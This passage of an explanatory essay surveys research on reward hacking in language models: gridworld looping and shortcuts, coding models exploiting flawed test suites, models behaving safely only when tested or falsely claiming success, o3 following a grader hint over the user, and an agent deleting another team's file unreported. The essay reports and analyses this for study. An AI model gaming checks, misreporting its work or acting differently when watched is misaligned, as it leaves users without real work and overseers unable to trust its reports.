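| Side effects | 37.42 / 28.52 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 42.40 / 34.10 | 32.32 / 22.82 |
| Off-switch | −46.55 / −45.92 | −33.36 / −17.77 | −8.92 / 30.41 | −1.64 / 41.27 |
| Boat race | −18.98 / −14.00 | 9.43 / 12.66 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 24.07 / 48.42 |

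In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini's visible reward was almost four times its hidden score, as one would expect if it spent time in the bucket. Qwen3 Instruct gained nothing from the bucket and had the best hidden score, but this was only about a third of the estimated maximum.

Çağatan and Zhao call these gaps specification gaming. But the models never saw the reward, so it can't be why they went to the bucket. They may have gone there because it looked like a destination.

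The absent supervisor world makes this clearer. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages 32 visible and 17 hidden points. All four models scored below that on both measures, and Çağatan and Zhao report that the models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They crossed the yellow tile even when they lost 30 points for it. An agent exploiting the reward would have avoided the tile in those episodes.

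### A good score by accident

In the off-switch world, Qwen3 Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.27 but a slightly negative visible reward. The hidden score ignores interrupted episodes, so an agent that leaves the switch alone does well on it.

The model's written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile on the map for an item to collect. It walked into the tile and, when the tile froze it, wrote that the item "must have been picked up". Each frozen episode lowered the visible score by about 50 points, which explains the low average. The hidden score does not distinguish this mistake from a deliberate choice to leave the switch alone.

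### Telling the model to complete laps

In one boat race episode, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single arrow tile after step 36. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it carried on. Qwen3 Thinking worked out from the map that it should go round the track and completed laps.

Qwen3 Instruct may have failed to race because nobody had told it to, so Çağatan and Zhao told it that its objective was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its visible reward rose from −19.94 to 6.82. They emphasise that it still did worse than Qwen3 Thinking, which had a hidden score of 48.42 without any instruction, but the one-sentence instruction closed more than half of that gap.

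They also describe the earlier behaviour of Qwen3 Instruct as a clear exploit, which is hard to reconcile with its visible reward. Perfect looping earns 25 points in 50 steps, but this model lost almost 20 points. It seems to have been bad at the boat race by either measure, and both scores improved when it was given an instruction explaining the task. Giving it more room to reason did not help without that instruction.

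### Training on the visible reward

To study learning, Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that runs several episodes from the same start (four in this study) and makes the choices in the better-scoring episodes more likely. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom in every world, and the gap between their visible and hidden scores was much smaller than it later became.

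| World | Best visible reward | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 25, for laps or looping | Looping at every size; about 22 visible and 0 hidden at 7 and 14 billion parameters |
| Absent supervisor | 44, for taking the shortcut only when unsupervised | About 25 visible and 10 hidden in two of three runs at 7 billion; about 40 and 25 at 14 billion |
| Island navigation | About 45, for reaching the goal | Mostly walking into the water; one run at 14 billion reached the goal |
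| Lava with a moved bridge | About 40, for reaching the goal | Steady improvement |

On the island, the visible reward and the hidden score are the same, and water ends the episode. The models wrongly treated water as the goal. Drowning early incurs fewer step penalties than wandering until time runs out, so training reinforced the mistake. Something similar happened with the pits in Jueng's lab, where the agent also ended the episode quickly although the goal was worth more.

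In the absent supervisor world, the approximate scores suggest that the largest model had learned the same loophole as A2C and Rainbow, even though its higher hidden score makes it look safer, and that the smaller models had not yet learned it. If half the episodes are supervised, an agent that always takes the shortcut can average at most 32 visible points. To reach 40, the largest model must have taken the long way in most supervised episodes. The 15-point gap between its visible and hidden scores implies that it took the shortcut nearly every time the supervisor was away.

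Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration and tried several remedies:

- They compared individual steps as well as whole episodes, to give credit more precisely. The results were the same in the absent supervisor and island worlds.
- They prompted the model to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. In the absent supervisor world, this delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.
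- They extended the model's record of its own moves from two steps to ten, also in the absent supervisor world. It made no difference.
- They added an entropy bonus, which rewards more varied output. A small bonus changed almost nothing, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

None of these remedies changes which behaviour earns the most reward. In the absent supervisor world, even an agent that explored perfectly would end up taking the shortcut when unsupervised. But better exploration could fully solve the problem on the island, where the reward is correct.

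### The loop cost almost nothing

The boat race is the most striking result, because models of every size ended up looping. Yet Qwen3 Thinking earned slightly more visible points by completing laps (24.07) than the trained models did by looping (about 22). The difference per episode is less than the 3 points earned for entering a single arrow tile.

The loopers earned almost 90% of the maximum visible reward, which is 25 and can be reached by either laps or loops. The paper gives the maximum as about 50, which makes their reward look like less than half of what was possible. It also says that training never sampled the "globally optimal" policy of completing laps, but that policy is uniquely best only by the hidden score. If a group of four episodes had contained one perfect run of laps and three of loops, all four would have earned the same reward, so GRPO would not have favored the laps.

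So the boat race is weak evidence that reward leads models to exploit loopholes. Something else must explain why they looped so consistently. Looping needs only two alternating moves, while a lap needs turns in four directions, so a model that sometimes misreads the map may earn slightly more by looping. Adding a small bonus for completed laps would be a useful test. If the models still looped, poor exploration or steering would explain this better than the tie in reward.

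### How prior knowledge limits exploration

The Q-learner in the peanut box keeps trying neglected actions at a fixed rate. A language model trained with GRPO explores by sampling from the probabilities it has already learned, with no fixed rate for neglected actions, and training can reinforce only what it samples.

Suppose a model takes the long way to the goal in one episode out of 100. A group of four episodes has about a 4% chance of including it. Training keeps making the shortcut more likely, so the long way becomes even rarer. Choosing each word more randomly doesn't help much, because a detour takes several unusual moves in a row. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, an online essay, describes this as a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model starts with can determine what it finally learns.

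Çağatan and Zhao say that a model's initial competence cuts its exploration short, because the model can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward. This is plausible, but their baseline results are hard to reconcile with it. Before training, the models averaged −50 or worse in the absent supervisor world, so it is very unlikely that they were heading for the goal competently. Perhaps they became competent early in training and then tried a narrower range of actions. Comparing models of the same size with different starting habits would test the explanation more directly.

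### Switching to whichever loophole still works

Programming tasks offer many more ways to cheat than a boat track. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed a 14-billion-parameter coding model through training and repeatedly asked it about the tests that scored its programs. The training reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes: a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early, or add a file that interferes with the tests. A complete suite measured the true reward, which the model didn't receive.

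The share of solutions that passed the complete suite rose to 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the flawed suite climbed to 86%. Before the hacking became common, the model had learned a good deal about the tests:

| What the model could do | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution was correct | 27 |
| Predict whether the flawed tests would accept it | 47 |
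| Explain how a solution could exploit them | 103 |
| Hack in at least 25% of its solutions, consistently | 164 |

Beigi and colleagues call this combination of abilities PRIME, short for the paper's title. PRIME gave some warning of later hacking. Among saved copies of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that scored high on the questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later.

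At step 180, the researchers made three copies of the model and closed two of the loopholes for each, leaving a different one open. Each copy moved to the loophole that still earned reward, and after 60 more steps that loophole accounted for at least 85% of its hacks. When they trained another copy on the true reward, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but its answers about the loopholes hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking became common again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

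An agent can relapse quickly without understanding the tests. Suppose the designer repairs the peanut box, the agent's twig estimate settles at 0.4, and then the sensor fails again. The agent now switches after four random twigs, compared with twelve the first time, so the relapse takes about 120 trials instead of 360. An agent using a table with an entry for each loophole could also switch to whichever one still earned reward.

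There is better evidence that the coding model had learned something about the tests. Its explanations of a particular loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using that loophole more. When the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with PRIME, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. This also increased ordinary failures, so they do not present it as a fix without side effects. They studied only programming tasks and loopholes they already knew about.

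Other attempts to produce reward hacking have failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning did not elicit it in Qwen 3 coding models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### Training environments with built-in loopholes

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games" that cover a wider range of tasks. In one, a prompt's writing style revealed whether it was a safety test, and models learned to behave safely only in tests. In another, models graded their own answers and learned to claim success when audits were rare. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful. In the fourth, models could change the score field in a file instead of solving the task.

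The self-grading game has a threshold much like the peanut box's. Suppose a false claim of success earns 1 point if no audit catches it and loses 4 points if one does, while an honest admission of failure earns nothing. Lying then has the higher expected reward whenever the designer audits fewer than one answer in five.

According to IBM Research, models discovered the self-grading and safety-test exploits by chance, and training then amplified them. Matching words, however, earned reward from the beginning. Some exploits carried over to new tasks, and training a second model on a cheating model's output made the second model cheat more. A Q-table's entry for twigs doesn't affect other tasks or agents in this way.

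It is less clear how reliably the models learned to cheat. An earlier summary, *Capability-Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk*, says they did so "consistently", while the conference version, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, says "often". The more cautious "often" seems wiser, because the researchers built the loopholes into all four games.

### Odd numbers, even numbers and the grader

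Unlike a Q-learner, which cannot think about its reward, a language model can write about it at length. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online essay, tests whether this ability affects what the model does. A user asks for an odd or an even number, and a stray block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards the opposite. The essay measures how often the model follows the grader instead of the user.

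It compares early and late copies from the capabilities training of OpenAI's model o3 with the released version. The late copy followed the grader most often. It did so when the metadata mentioned a reward, score or grade, but not when it mentioned a cost or loss, so it was not simply copying whatever stood out. It even decoded a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. Neither telling it that following the hint would be misaligned nor threatening human review stopped it completely, and it sometimes dismissed the threat as a bluff.

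One commenter on the essay argues that a model with a long-term plan would not reveal itself for such a trivial reward, so this one probably cares only about the current episode. The reply is that nobody can tell, partly because the model often reasons that nobody will catch it or that the developers want it to follow the hint.

What a model writes about a grader may also have little influence on its choice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred one programming style and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model tries to please the grader, the two copies should choose different styles. This difference grew over o3's capabilities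 training, while the influence of other authorities stayed comparatively flat.

Højmark and colleagues point out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A coding model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader. Conversely, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that o3 came to reason more about grading and oversight during a part of its training when successful reward hacking in its training environments remained very low.

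### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each model cheats, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian.

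| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A low average can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

The tracker also counts behavior other than tricks that raise a score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This resembles what happens in the side-effects gridworld when the agent leaves a box stuck in a corner.

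A program can calculate the hidden score exactly in a gridworld, but cheating is harder to measure elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in other models' reasoning and actions. Since this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) brings some of a gridworld's precision to realistic computer tasks by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. But this method does not measure how many other loopholes a model has found.

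Single-agent worlds also leave out what happens when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.
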